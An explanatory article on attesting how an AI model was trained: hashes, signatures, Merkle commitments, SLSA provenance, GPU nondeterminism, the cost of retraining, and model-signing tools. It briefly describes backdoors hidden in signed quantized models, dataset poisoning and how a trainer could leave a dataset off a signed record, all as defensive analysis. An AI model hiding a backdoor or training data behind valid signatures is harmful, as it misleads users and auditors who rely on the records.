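# Attesting how an AI model was trained when the training cannot be repeated

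## Build provenance and training runs: the basic ideas

Training attestation means giving outsiders evidence they can check themselves about how an AI model was made. Most of its tools come from software engineering, where engineers call a record of how a program was built its build provenance. A model here is a set of files full of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted over many rounds until the model predicts its training data well. The trainer is the party that runs the program. Trainers usually publish a short description, called a model card, with the weights. A verifier is anyone who wants to check the model card without having run the training.

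Suppose a company releases a language model and states in the model card that it trained on two public datasets and a licensed news archive, and left out all medical records. Someone who downloads the model may have the same questions people ask of any program. Google (2023), in a post on its security blog, listed who published the model, what training code and datasets were used, and whether somebody could have tampered with the model during training or swapped it afterwards. The model files alone answer very little of this, because nothing visible in the weights connects them to a news archive. Publishing the code and data is not enough either. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* argues that openness falls short without a reliable way to tie a particular set of weights to the published code and data.

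### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle roots

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the value from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so if a downloaded file's hash matches the one the publisher listed, the two files are, for all practical purposes, identical. transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024), a summary of a conference talk, describes a typical model as a directory of disparate files, often several hundred gigabytes in all. To cover the whole model, a publisher can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes.

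A hash can show that two files are the same but not where they came from. An intruder who replaces the weights on a server can also replace the hash published beside them. To make such a replacement detectable, the trainer uses a private key to create a digital signature on the hash, and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can check the signature. If the intruder changes even one weight, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The intruder cannot create a new one without the private key.

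A valid signature does not prove that the signer told the truth. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem in quantized models, the compressed copies that many people run on their own computers. Someone who compresses a model can hide a backdoor in the file and sign it, and the signature will be as valid as one on a faithful copy.

Publishing a hash can also serve as a commitment, which lets others check later that data existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. Suppose a trainer publishes the hash of a private dataset on 1 March and trains in April. In June, an auditor receives the dataset under a confidentiality agreement and hashes it. If the values match, this is exactly the dataset the trainer committed to on 1 March. A hash alone doesn't hide short or guessable data. If a trainer commits to the random seed 42 by publishing the hash of "42",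 anyone can find the seed by hashing small numbers until one matches. To prevent this, the trainer hashes the seed together with a long random string and reveals both later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to the dataset and the weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about the committed material. Without such a proof, a commitment shows only that the data existed, not that anyone trained on it.

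One hash over a whole dataset has a drawback: to check a single record, the auditor needs all the others. A Merkle root avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take four documents A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

```
h_AB = H( H(A), H(B) )
h_CD = H( H(C), H(D) )
root = H( h_AB, h_CD )
```

The trainer publishes only the root. To show later that C is in the collection, the trainer hands over C, the hash of D, and h_AB. The verifier hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D to get h_CD, combines h_CD with h_AB, and compares the result with the root. A and B stay private. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof, so for a billion records the proof is about 30 hashes long, less than a kilobyte.

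How finely to apply this to training data is an open choice. In a Google white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) weigh options from noting a dataset's address to encoding every record in a structure that would reveal whether training used a specific example. The same construction works for other collections. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of deep-learning runs, uses a single Merkle root to commit to all the copies of the weights saved during one epoch (one pass through the data).

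### Provenance records: in-toto and SLSA

A bare hash means only what the two sides have agreed it means. in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, provides a common format for signing explicit claims about artifacts. Its most important part is the statement, which has three main fields: the subject gives the hash of each artifact, the predicate type names the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. An envelope around the statement holds the signature. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject purely by its hash, so a statement still applies to a file after it is renamed, but not after even one byte of it changes. The whole package is a signed attestation. It differs from a hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report on the software loaded on it.

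in-toto leaves the content of the predicate open. For build records the usual choice is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", a specification that grew out of Google's internal controls and now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation. If a training job produced SLSA provenance, an abridged and invented example might look like this:

```
subject                 weights.safetensors, sha256 9f3c...
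predicateType           SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  builder.id            training service of cluster X
  externalParameters    code repository, branch, config file
  resolvedDependencies  code commit 7be1...
                        news archive, sha256 c02d...
                        base model, sha256 51aa...
```

These fields deserve different amounts of trust. The builder identity names the platform that ran the job and wrote the record, and a verifier has to trust that platform either on faith or because it has been assessed. The external parameters are whatever the user asked for. SLSA treats them as untrusted, and the verifier must compare them with the values expected for a proper build of the artifact. The resolved dependencies are the artifacts that the job fetched, and SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness for them at every level it has defined. That gap is tolerable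 for an ordinary program, but this field is the natural place to record a model's datasets, so a record could satisfy the highest level and still omit a dataset.

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) came out in November 2025. It added requirements for how organisations manage source code and kept build levels 0 to 3.

| Build level | What the level demands | What it guards against | What forgery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
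| L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes | Trivial effort |
| L2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build | A vulnerability beyond the means of most attackers |

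SLSA suggests a level 4 but does not define it. The idea comes from an early draft that required a full list of dependencies, builds that use nothing outside that list, and builds that other platforms can reproduce. Those would be the most useful requirements for training data, and probably the hardest for a trainer to meet.

### Two ways to check a build claim

One way to check a build is to repeat it. If the same source and tools always give the same bytes, an independent party can rebuild the program and compare hashes, and nobody has to trust the original builder. Making builds reproducible took the Debian project, which maintains a large Linux distribution, about a decade of engineering. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in its "bookworm" release now come out identical in continuous tests that deliberately vary the environment. In May, Debian's *bits from the release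 team* (2026) announced that the software that moves packages towards the next release now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible.

Even where rebuilding works, one attack can corrupt all the rebuilders if they run the same vulnerable pipeline. And if the source code is malicious, software faithfully rebuilt from it will be malicious too.

The other way is to trust a hardened builder. The verifier checks one signature and confirms that the builder and the parameters are the expected ones. This takes far less work than repeating the build, but the result is only as trustworthy as the builder. An attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, showed this weakness on 11 May 2026. The attacker submitted a proposed change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and a misconfigured job ran the attacker's code with the trusted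 project's privileges. The code planted malicious files in a cache used by the project's release job. When that job ran, the planted code read an identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package artifacts. Each had a cryptographically valid attestation that named the correct repository and workflow.

SLSA (2026) corrected several reports that had described these as level 3 attestations. npm's provenance reaches level 2, and level 3's isolation rules forbid the shared cache and exposed credentials that the attack relied on. SLSA also concedes that a stricter level moves the root of trust without removing it. On GitHub's current route to level 3, for example, trust passes from each developer to whoever controls a shared workflow. Independent rebuilders would not have loaded the poisoned cache, and if the build was reproducible, their output would have differed from the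 published package.

Model publishers have barely begun on either route. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in the GGUF format on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. None of the 198 that qualified recorded enough for a stranger to regenerate the file from the full-size weights, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. In a trial on four repositories, however, the researchers rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary x86 machines after supplying two settings that the model cards omitted. But a verifier can experiment with quantization because it is a small job compared with training.

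### A training run as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps. In each one the program takes a batch of data, lets the model make its predictions, measures the error, works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that error, and moves the weight slightly that way. Most training programs also keep an optimizer state, such as running averages of past changes, which influences the next move. Write s(t) for the weights and optimizer state after t steps, and b(t) for the batch that comes next. Then

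```
s(t+1) = update( s(t), b(t), code, settings, randomness )
```

The chain begins at s(0), which is either random numbers generated from a seed or the weights of an existing model. The order of the data determines which examples make up each b(t). After the last step T, the trainer releases the weights in s(T). During training, the program periodically saves copies of s(t), called checkpoints, mainly so that it can resume from one after a crash.

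Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a different batch at step 10 generally changes s(11) and everything after it. The final weights therefore depend on the entire history, but nobody can recover that history from them. The stretch between two checkpoints is itself a small training run with a known start and end, so someone could check it without checking the rest.

Training fits Chaudhuri and colleagues' definition of a build, which is the transformation of input artifacts, plus some parameters, into output artifacts. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large generative models, lists the inputs as the architecture, the training dataset, a configuration with the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and the tokenizer, which cuts text into units. The output is the trained model. In SLSA's terms, the configuration would be a parameter,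 the datasets and any base model would be dependencies, and the weights would be the subject.

Training differs from a software build in several ways. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a typical build follows a script on one hosted system, takes little time and costs little to repeat. Training often consists of improvised stages across several systems, which nobody records in one place. It is so expensive that many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running, so inputs can enter in more ways than they can in a build system. Training also relies on specialised hardware, which makes it harder to isolate. Datasets change through cleaning and copying without getting a new version number, and they are too large for people to review after each change. *SciCheck* adds that researchers work out the training procedure as they go, so a provenance system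 cannot require them to specify it in advance. Even with perfect records, a second run on the same inputs seldom produces the same weights.

A released model has usually been through several such runs, for example a long one on general text, a shorter one on conversations, and then quantization. Each run takes the previous run's output as a dependency. SLSA's levels do not carry over from one artifact to the next, so a company could attest its fine-tuning flawlessly even if it knew nothing about the base model.

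### What trainers claim, and which trainers to guard against

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that trainers issue their claims as in-toto predicates tied to the hash of the weights. The claims it lists cover the lineage of data and code, the software environment, a summary of hyperparameters and random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, and run records such as start and end times. It is a position paper with no measurements yet, but the list gives a fair idea of what a thorough trainer could record. The claims that matter most to a verifier concern the code, the data included and excluded, the base model, and the amount of computing used.

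Claims about code, included data and excluded data differ in how hard they are to support. A claim about code is that one particular program ran, and a hash identifies that program. For included data, the trainer can point to a record under a Merkle root, but must then show that the run used the collection. Claims about excluded data are harder to support because they cover every step. To show that no medical records went in, the trainer must account for every batch in the run and for whatever produced s(0), and a single unrecorded batch is enough to make the claim false. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also distinguishes between showing that a run used some data and showing that it did not, and notes that statistical methods for tracing training data can usually establish only that it did.

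The other two claims implicitly rule something out. "We trained this from scratch" means that s(0) was random and that nobody else's weights entered later. A trainer can easily support the claim that a run used at least a certain amount of computing by showing the work. The claim that it used at most that amount requires evidence that no further work took place on machines the verifier never saw.

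The amount of evidence needed depends on what might have gone wrong. An honest but careless trainer may publish a model card that contains mistakes. For example, the card may list version 1.1 of a dataset when the training job read version 1.2, or a filter for medical records may have crashed halfway through without anyone noticing. An automatic record, even an unsigned one at SLSA level 1, catches many of these mistakes.

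A compromised trainer also wants the truth, but someone else has interfered. An outsider may have poisoned a dataset, or an insider may have overwritten a few weights before release. Signatures and isolated builders are meant for this case, and the TanStack attack illustrates what can happen without isolation.

SLSA does not cover trainers who lie about how they trained a model. Its design assumes that the builder is independent of the party making the software. A company that trains a large model on its own cluster runs the platform, writes the logs and holds the signing key, so the builder's claims are just the trainer's own. A signature still has some value, because it shows who is responsible if a lie is later discovered, and that may deter a firm with something to lose.

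Renting a hardened builder from someone else would give only limited protection against a dishonest trainer. Even at level 3, the user's own build steps may supply the hash of the output, and those steps can call on an outside machine. The trainer could therefore run a job that fetches weights made elsewhere and presents them as its result. The fetching code would be in the recorded source, but a verifier would have to read that source closely to notice it.

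## Why a training run cannot simply be rebuilt

Repeating a training job offline would expose a trainer who had downloaded the weights instead of training them, because the download would fail. A full repeat could also settle many other claims about a run. But the second run may produce different weights even if the trainer was honest, and it may cost more than any verifier can pay. These problems need separate solutions, because making a run perfectly reproducible does not make it cheaper to repeat.

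### How the order of a sum changes its result

Training programs store most of their numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 therefore has no effect, because the result rounds straight back to 100,000,000. So the same three numbers can give two answers:

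```
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                      =  1
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000  =  100,000,000 - 100,000,000  =  0
```

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. This can happen even when the numbers are not extreme. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, roughly 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders. The 32-bit sums differ slightly, and after rounding to 16 bits, one is 23.375 and the other is 23.390625.

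A single training step contains an enormous number of such sums. If one comes out differently, the difference carries into every later step and can become large over a long run. Two models that diverged this way may have similar overall accuracy but give different outputs for many inputs.

### What changes the order

Large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The program for one operation on a GPU is called a kernel. To add up a long list quickly, a kernel splits it among many processing units, and each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary from run to run. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others. They repeated an identical calculation ten times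 for the backward pass, the stage that works out how to change the weights. The largest deviation averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on which tokens could attend to which, and was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

Most operations don't have this problem. An operation that treats each number separately has no sum to reorder, and many sums stay within one processing unit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, traces the problem mainly to a few places in the backward pass, including the attention calculation. Another is in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks. In these models, several GPUs write to the same buffer at once, and timing determines where each result is stored.

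GPUs that train a model together also have to combine their results, and how those results are grouped depends on how the engineers divided the work. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of the same layer and add up their partial answers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that changing the number of slices can change a model's output even when the model always picks the most likely next token. This could affect a verifier who has fewer GPUs than the trainer, or a trainer who has to rearrange the job after a machine fails.

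Changing the type of GPU causes a similar problem. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and still got different weights. Chips with different numbers of processing units divide a calculation differently, and differences in their memory affect the timing. The researchers eventually got exact matches on small models by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions.

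Software updates can change the arithmetic too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and release, but generally not across versions or GPU types. *Integrated Reproducibility with Self-describing Machine Learning Models* (Wonsil, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) points out that when several models are trained with the same random number generator, the seed reproduces only the first. The generator's internal state changes with every draw, so to reproduce the others, a verifier also needs its state when each model's training began.

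Manual interventions can make a rerun differ from the original run even if every kernel is deterministic. Suppose the model's error jumps at step 40,000, and an engineer goes back to the checkpoint at step 39,500, skips 200 batches and halves the learning rate. A rerun from the original configuration file will follow a different path from step 39,500 onwards. The verifier needs a record of what the engineer did, as well as of the data and code.

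### Which claims a match would support

Wonsil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproduction: bit-wise exact, execution-exact (the same operations, though the numbers may differ) and same recipe. A verifier can use each kind to check different claims.

| Reproduction | What agrees | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact | Every bit of the final weights | The declared code, data and starting weights lead to exactly these weights | The history of any base model, and work done on other machines |
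| Same operations | The program's operations, with some numerical drift | The declared process could have produced weights like these | Changes small enough to pass as numerical noise |
| Same recipe | The general method, perhaps in other software | The method produces a model of about this quality | How the trainer made the released weights |

Only a bit-exact match strongly supports a claim that certain data was excluded from training. If the trainer had secretly added a batch of medical records, the final weights would almost certainly differ from those the verifier obtains without it. The verifier must still inspect the declared data, because the weights would also match if the declared data included those records. With a same-operations rerun, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest trainer can try to stay within that limit. Over a complete run, the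 honest drift may be so large that the verifier learns very little from comparing weights.

A same-recipe rerun is closer to replicating a scientific experiment. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI sets roughly this standard, requiring enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta points out that meeting this standard does not let anyone confirm that the released weights came from the disclosed procedure. Even a release with all 17 components in the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework might not let a user rebuild the same weights bit for bit.

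Bit-exact retraining does work for smaller models. MERIT, a system by Wonsil and colleagues, uses a record stored inside each model to retrain models made with a Java library. It restores the state of the random number generator and controls the order of parallel sums. Hatta also cites a framework by Chen and colleagues that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one.

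### The price of determinism

The obvious way to make a GPU calculation repeatable is to make its processing units add their results in a fixed order, but units that finish early then have to wait. In FlashAttention-3, a popular set of attention kernels, Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode slowed the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

Attention is only part of a training step, so the effect on the whole step is smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the whole-step effect in June, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), because their proposed proof system depends on bit-exact training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, choosing a deterministic option for each operation.

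| Length of training text, in tokens | Normal step | Deterministic step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Attention accounted for most of the overhead, which is why the overhead grew with the length of the text. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication between the GPUs added almost nothing.

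The communication result applies to a method that divides the stored weights among GPUs but gathers each layer's weights before using them. Tensor parallelism is much harder to make deterministic because it needs a sum across GPUs at every layer. On the fast links inside one machine, the usual method for computing that sum stopped being deterministic above 128 MB, and the alternatives that stayed deterministic lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth.

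It isn't clear how much this would slow down a real run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the better alternative could add 6–10% to the step time, but that the effect is probably small in practice because the GPUs can calculate while they communicate. They illustrate the smaller effect with a 100 MB sum, which is below the size at which the problem appeared. They propose a custom kernel to avoid the slowdown, but have not yet measured it on a full training step. The 1.6–8.2% range is therefore good evidence for a modest setup, but weaker evidence for a large model that combines several ways of dividing the work.

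Newer kernels suggest that the attention overhead, at least, is not permanent. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that units spend less time waiting their turn, which made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. The average speedup for a whole block of the model was about 5%.

*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting by adding integers, whose total is the same in any order. Every unit first calculates the same upper limit for the sum and uses it to choose a common scale. It then rounds its own contribution to a whole number on that scale and adds it as soon as it is ready. The rounding error has a known bound. On an H100, the backward pass ran 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. This result comes from a single-author preprint and covers one operation, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, the method could remove most of the largest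 item in the overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported.

### Is determinism becoming normal?

Much of the recent work concerns inference, the use of a finished model. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times. The settings allowed no randomness, yet the model gave 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd. The cause was batching, not the order in which processing units finished. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and its kernels can group their sums differently when the batch size changes. Batch-invariant kernels, which group sums the same way at any batch size, gave 1,000 identical answers.

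*LLM-42*, a January 2026 paper, argues that these kernels are a poor fit for commercial services. In its test, a single request that required determinism slowed the entire batch, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. It proposes generating text at normal speed, checking only the requests that need determinism, and redoing any tokens that fail the check.

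The argument that determinism is too slow has since become weaker. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the server switching between them. They fixed the few values that control the switching, which kept the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal on two models. Existing deterministic modes took 1.67–10.3 times as long.

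Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice, but they offer no survey to support this. *DeepSeek-V4* is better evidence, because it describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels throughout the company's training and inference and explains how its engineers built them. The "minimal performance overhead" it reports is the developer's own assessment. The motive for determinism is believable, because engineers who can repeat a failure exactly have a much better chance of finding the faulty chip or line of code.

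Reinforcement learning provides another reason to make calculations match exactly. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model learns from the ratings. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. If the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, the updates are based on wrong values, and training can become unstable or collapse. Xin and colleagues made the probabilities match bit for bit, and generation took only 3% longer. Their run stayed stable, while the standard setup collapsed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* also reports an exact match between a generator that splits each layer across GPUs and a trainer that doesn't.

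Even if two programs agree during one run, a second run may not match the first. A verifier still needs the same kind of kernels, especially in reinforcement learning, where the model produces part of its own training data. One different bit can change a token, as in the 80 answers above, and the model in the rerun will then train on different text.

Large developers are probably making training deterministic more often, for their own reasons, but their needs are easier to meet than a verifier's. An engineer who is debugging can use the same cluster and software as the original run. An outsider may have neither, and a single nondeterministic component is enough to prevent a bit-exact match.

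### The cost of running it again

Even if training were perfectly deterministic, repeating a large run would be expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, cite published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta reported using 16,384 H100s to perform about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, that would take 67 days, or about 26 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing alone would cost roughly $53 million, close to the low end of the published range. The largest runs since 2024 have probably cost more.

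To rebuild the run, a verifier would have to find a similar cluster and run it for about two months, and the trainer would have to hand over all the data. Few organisations apart from governments and rival AI companies could do this, and a trainer is unlikely to give a rival its data. Hatta, who wants reproducible builds to become a requirement for AI, accepts that demanding a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices. He proposes starting with small models and letting outside parties rebuild only parts of larger runs.

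Replaying only part of the run reduces both problems. If a run had 100,000 equally expensive steps and cost $60 million to $120 million, repeating 100 steps would cost about $60,000 to $120,000. Numerical differences would have only 100 steps to grow, so even an inexact replay could be informative. The verifier would still need a large machine, because the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 GB and an H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory. The trainer would also need to have saved the weights and optimizer state at the start of those steps, along with the data order, the random number generator states and the exact software versions.

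## Signed records from whoever ran the training

A trainer who keeps the records needed for a partial replay can also sign them. Signing takes very little computation and gives outsiders something they can check immediately. Some companies already sign the models they publish, but their signatures mostly cover finished files. Outsiders still have to take the trainer's word for any claims in a record about the training itself.

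### From job launch to release

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed claims by content. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim might report a test score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". The user first decides whether to trust A and then checks the signature. If a claim proves false, the user can trust A less in future.

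A trainer can make such claims at several points:

| Moment | What the trainer can hash and sign | What a verifier still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Job launch | Datasets, code, configuration, base model | The job used these inputs and no others |
| Each checkpoint | The checkpoint, the previous one, the data used in between | Training on that data leads from one to the other |
| End of training | Final weights and logs | The weights came out of this job |
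| Evaluation | Test results, with the hash of the weights | Somebody ran the test as described |
| Publication | Every file in the release | Nobody altered the weights after training |
| Conversion | The new file, the original's hash, the settings | The conversion was faithful |

CoSAI advises signing as early as possible. Suppose training ends on a Friday, an insider swaps the weights over the weekend, and the company signs them on Monday. The signature will verify, because it covers the swapped files. If the company had signed the original weights on Friday, the swapped files would have failed verification.

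### Model signing

The most developed tool is the model-signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a stable version in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the file format in June. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

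The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an existing online account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, that used Sigstore to sign each model automatically during upload and recorded each signature in a transparency log. Automatic signing is convenient, but the signature only identifies the account that uploaded the files.

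NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model in its NGC catalogue just before publishing it. One example is a signed version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature lets a user confirm that the files came from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA is poorly placed to attest to how Meta trained the model.

Adoption elsewhere is at an earlier stage. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview" in version 1.3.2 of its signing product. Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add training data sources and hardware details to the format's optional section for extra information. In September 2025, CoSAI still described signed provenance as something for future releases. According to the page for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project aims to let users check claims about integrity and provenance instead of trusting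 the trainer, but so far the signatures let them check only integrity.

### Records that reach back to the data

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed labels on photos and videos, called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to models and datasets. A credential contains a file's hash and lists its ingredients, which can have credentials of their own. For example, the ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A trainer can also issue a credential for each checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. Model and dataset files usually have no room for an embedded credential, so it goes in a separate file.

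C2PA points out that an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered, so it suggests credentials for the divisions as well. Version 2.2 of the guidance covers most of the history a verifier would want. But it is advice on using a format, and some of the details that matter most, such as the hyperparameters and the security of the training environment, appear under "future guidance".

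*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would extend the chain to the model's answers. It describes five signed records. The first contains a Merkle root over the hashes of all the training documents. The second contains the hash of the weights and the hash of the first record. The other three cover quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives, and each includes the hash of the record before it. A user could follow the hashes from an answer back to the training data.

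Following the chain confirms that nobody has altered the records, but as with any commitment, it doesn't confirm that the training job read the listed documents. In the dataset record, the trainer also reports whether all the data is licensed and how many documents a screening for poisoned data flagged.

The proposal is far from being a standard. It is an individual draft by one author, who works at the company CyberSecAI, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite an August revision, which would keep the draft valid until about February 2027.

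### A record with a missing dataset

Suppose the company that claims to have used two public datasets and a news archive also trained on a folder of medical records. It leaves the folder out and signs this record:

```
training data   public dataset 1   Merkle root 41d0...
                public dataset 2   Merkle root 8ae6...
                news archive       Merkle root c02d...
weights         sha256 9f3c...
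signed by       the company
```

A customer downloads the model and finds that the signature is valid and the hash of the weights matches. An auditor receives the three datasets under a confidentiality agreement, recomputes their Merkle roots and gets the same values. The news publisher asks for proof that one of its articles is in the archive and receives a valid proof. Every check compares the record with something the record lists, so no check can reveal the fourth folder. A public log would preserve the false record but would not correct it.

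A signed record can leave out training data even when no one is dishonest. An engineer may write the record from the configuration file, unaware that the job also reads an old data folder.

The signature can still deter a lie, but only if the truth might come out some other way, for example through a former employee who has the training job's real file list. It deters somebody who publishes a single model under a new name much less.

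### Letting a platform write the record

The company could leave out the folder because it wrote its own record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that takes this job away from the trainer. It produces a signed bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components that went into a model. A job runs as follows:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model to train, and settings such as the number of epochs. The interface does not accept training scripts.
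2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which downloads the inputs into an isolated container.
3. The worker runs one of the platform's own training programs. It also records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. When training ends, the worker hashes the inputs and outputs, including the logs and test results. It lists the hashes in a signed in-toto record.
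5. The worker creates the bill of materials in CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, with a reference to the in-toto record. It signs the bill and uploads everything to storage.

A verifier can submit the bill to the platform, which checks both signatures. The verifier can also submit any single file to see whether its hash matches the record.

The platform bans user code because the same worker trains the model and writes the record, so a user's script could skip the recording step, swap a file or falsify the bill. Model files are also a risk, because a model in Keras, a popular format, can contain a custom layer that runs code when somebody loads it. The platform therefore loads models in a restricted mode, although Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get around it.

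Because of the ban, the platform supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using TensorFlow, so nobody could train a large language model on it. Its developers call it a proof of concept and say it is not ready for production.

They measured the overhead on one computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether the job ran for 5 epochs or 100, because the platform creates it once, after training. That added about 3% to the shortest job, which trained for 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% to the longest, which trained for 231 seconds. Larger files would take longer to hash. At an assumed 1 GB per second, hashing the 810 GB of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 13 minutes, which is trivial for a run that lasts weeks. The computing overhead is therefore a minor objection compared with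 the loss of freedom.

Such a platform would have made the missing dataset much harder to hide. Its worker hashes every dataset it downloads, so the company couldn't train on the medical folder there and leave it off the list. It would have to try something else:

- It could mix the medical records into the news archive before uploading it. The platform would record the hash of the mixture, and an auditor who received the data could find the records. The hash would also differ from that of the publisher's original archive.
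- It could train on the medical records elsewhere and submit the result as the base model. The record would list the base model's hash but not its history, so a verifier would have to ask for a separate record of how the company made it.
- It could do all the training elsewhere and sign its own record. This would fail if customers accepted only records with the platform's signature.

A builder at SLSA level 3 might not catch the omission, because it can run the user's own steps and does not have to list everything those steps fetch. The platform also has to control or record every way data can reach the job.

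The verifier now has to trust the platform instead of trusting the trainer to list the inputs. AIBoMGen signs every record with a single key, so a dishonest operator or anyone who stole the key could create a valid record for any model. The evaluation does not cover unknown flaws or backdoors in the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, so that the trainer would not control the platform.

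Large AI developers would probably not accept a fixed training program, because much of their work is changing it. The researchers hope trusted hardware could eventually let users run their own code without giving them control of the record.

### Checking records before using a model

These records help only if someone checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but verification is still a manual step in the systems that download and serve them.

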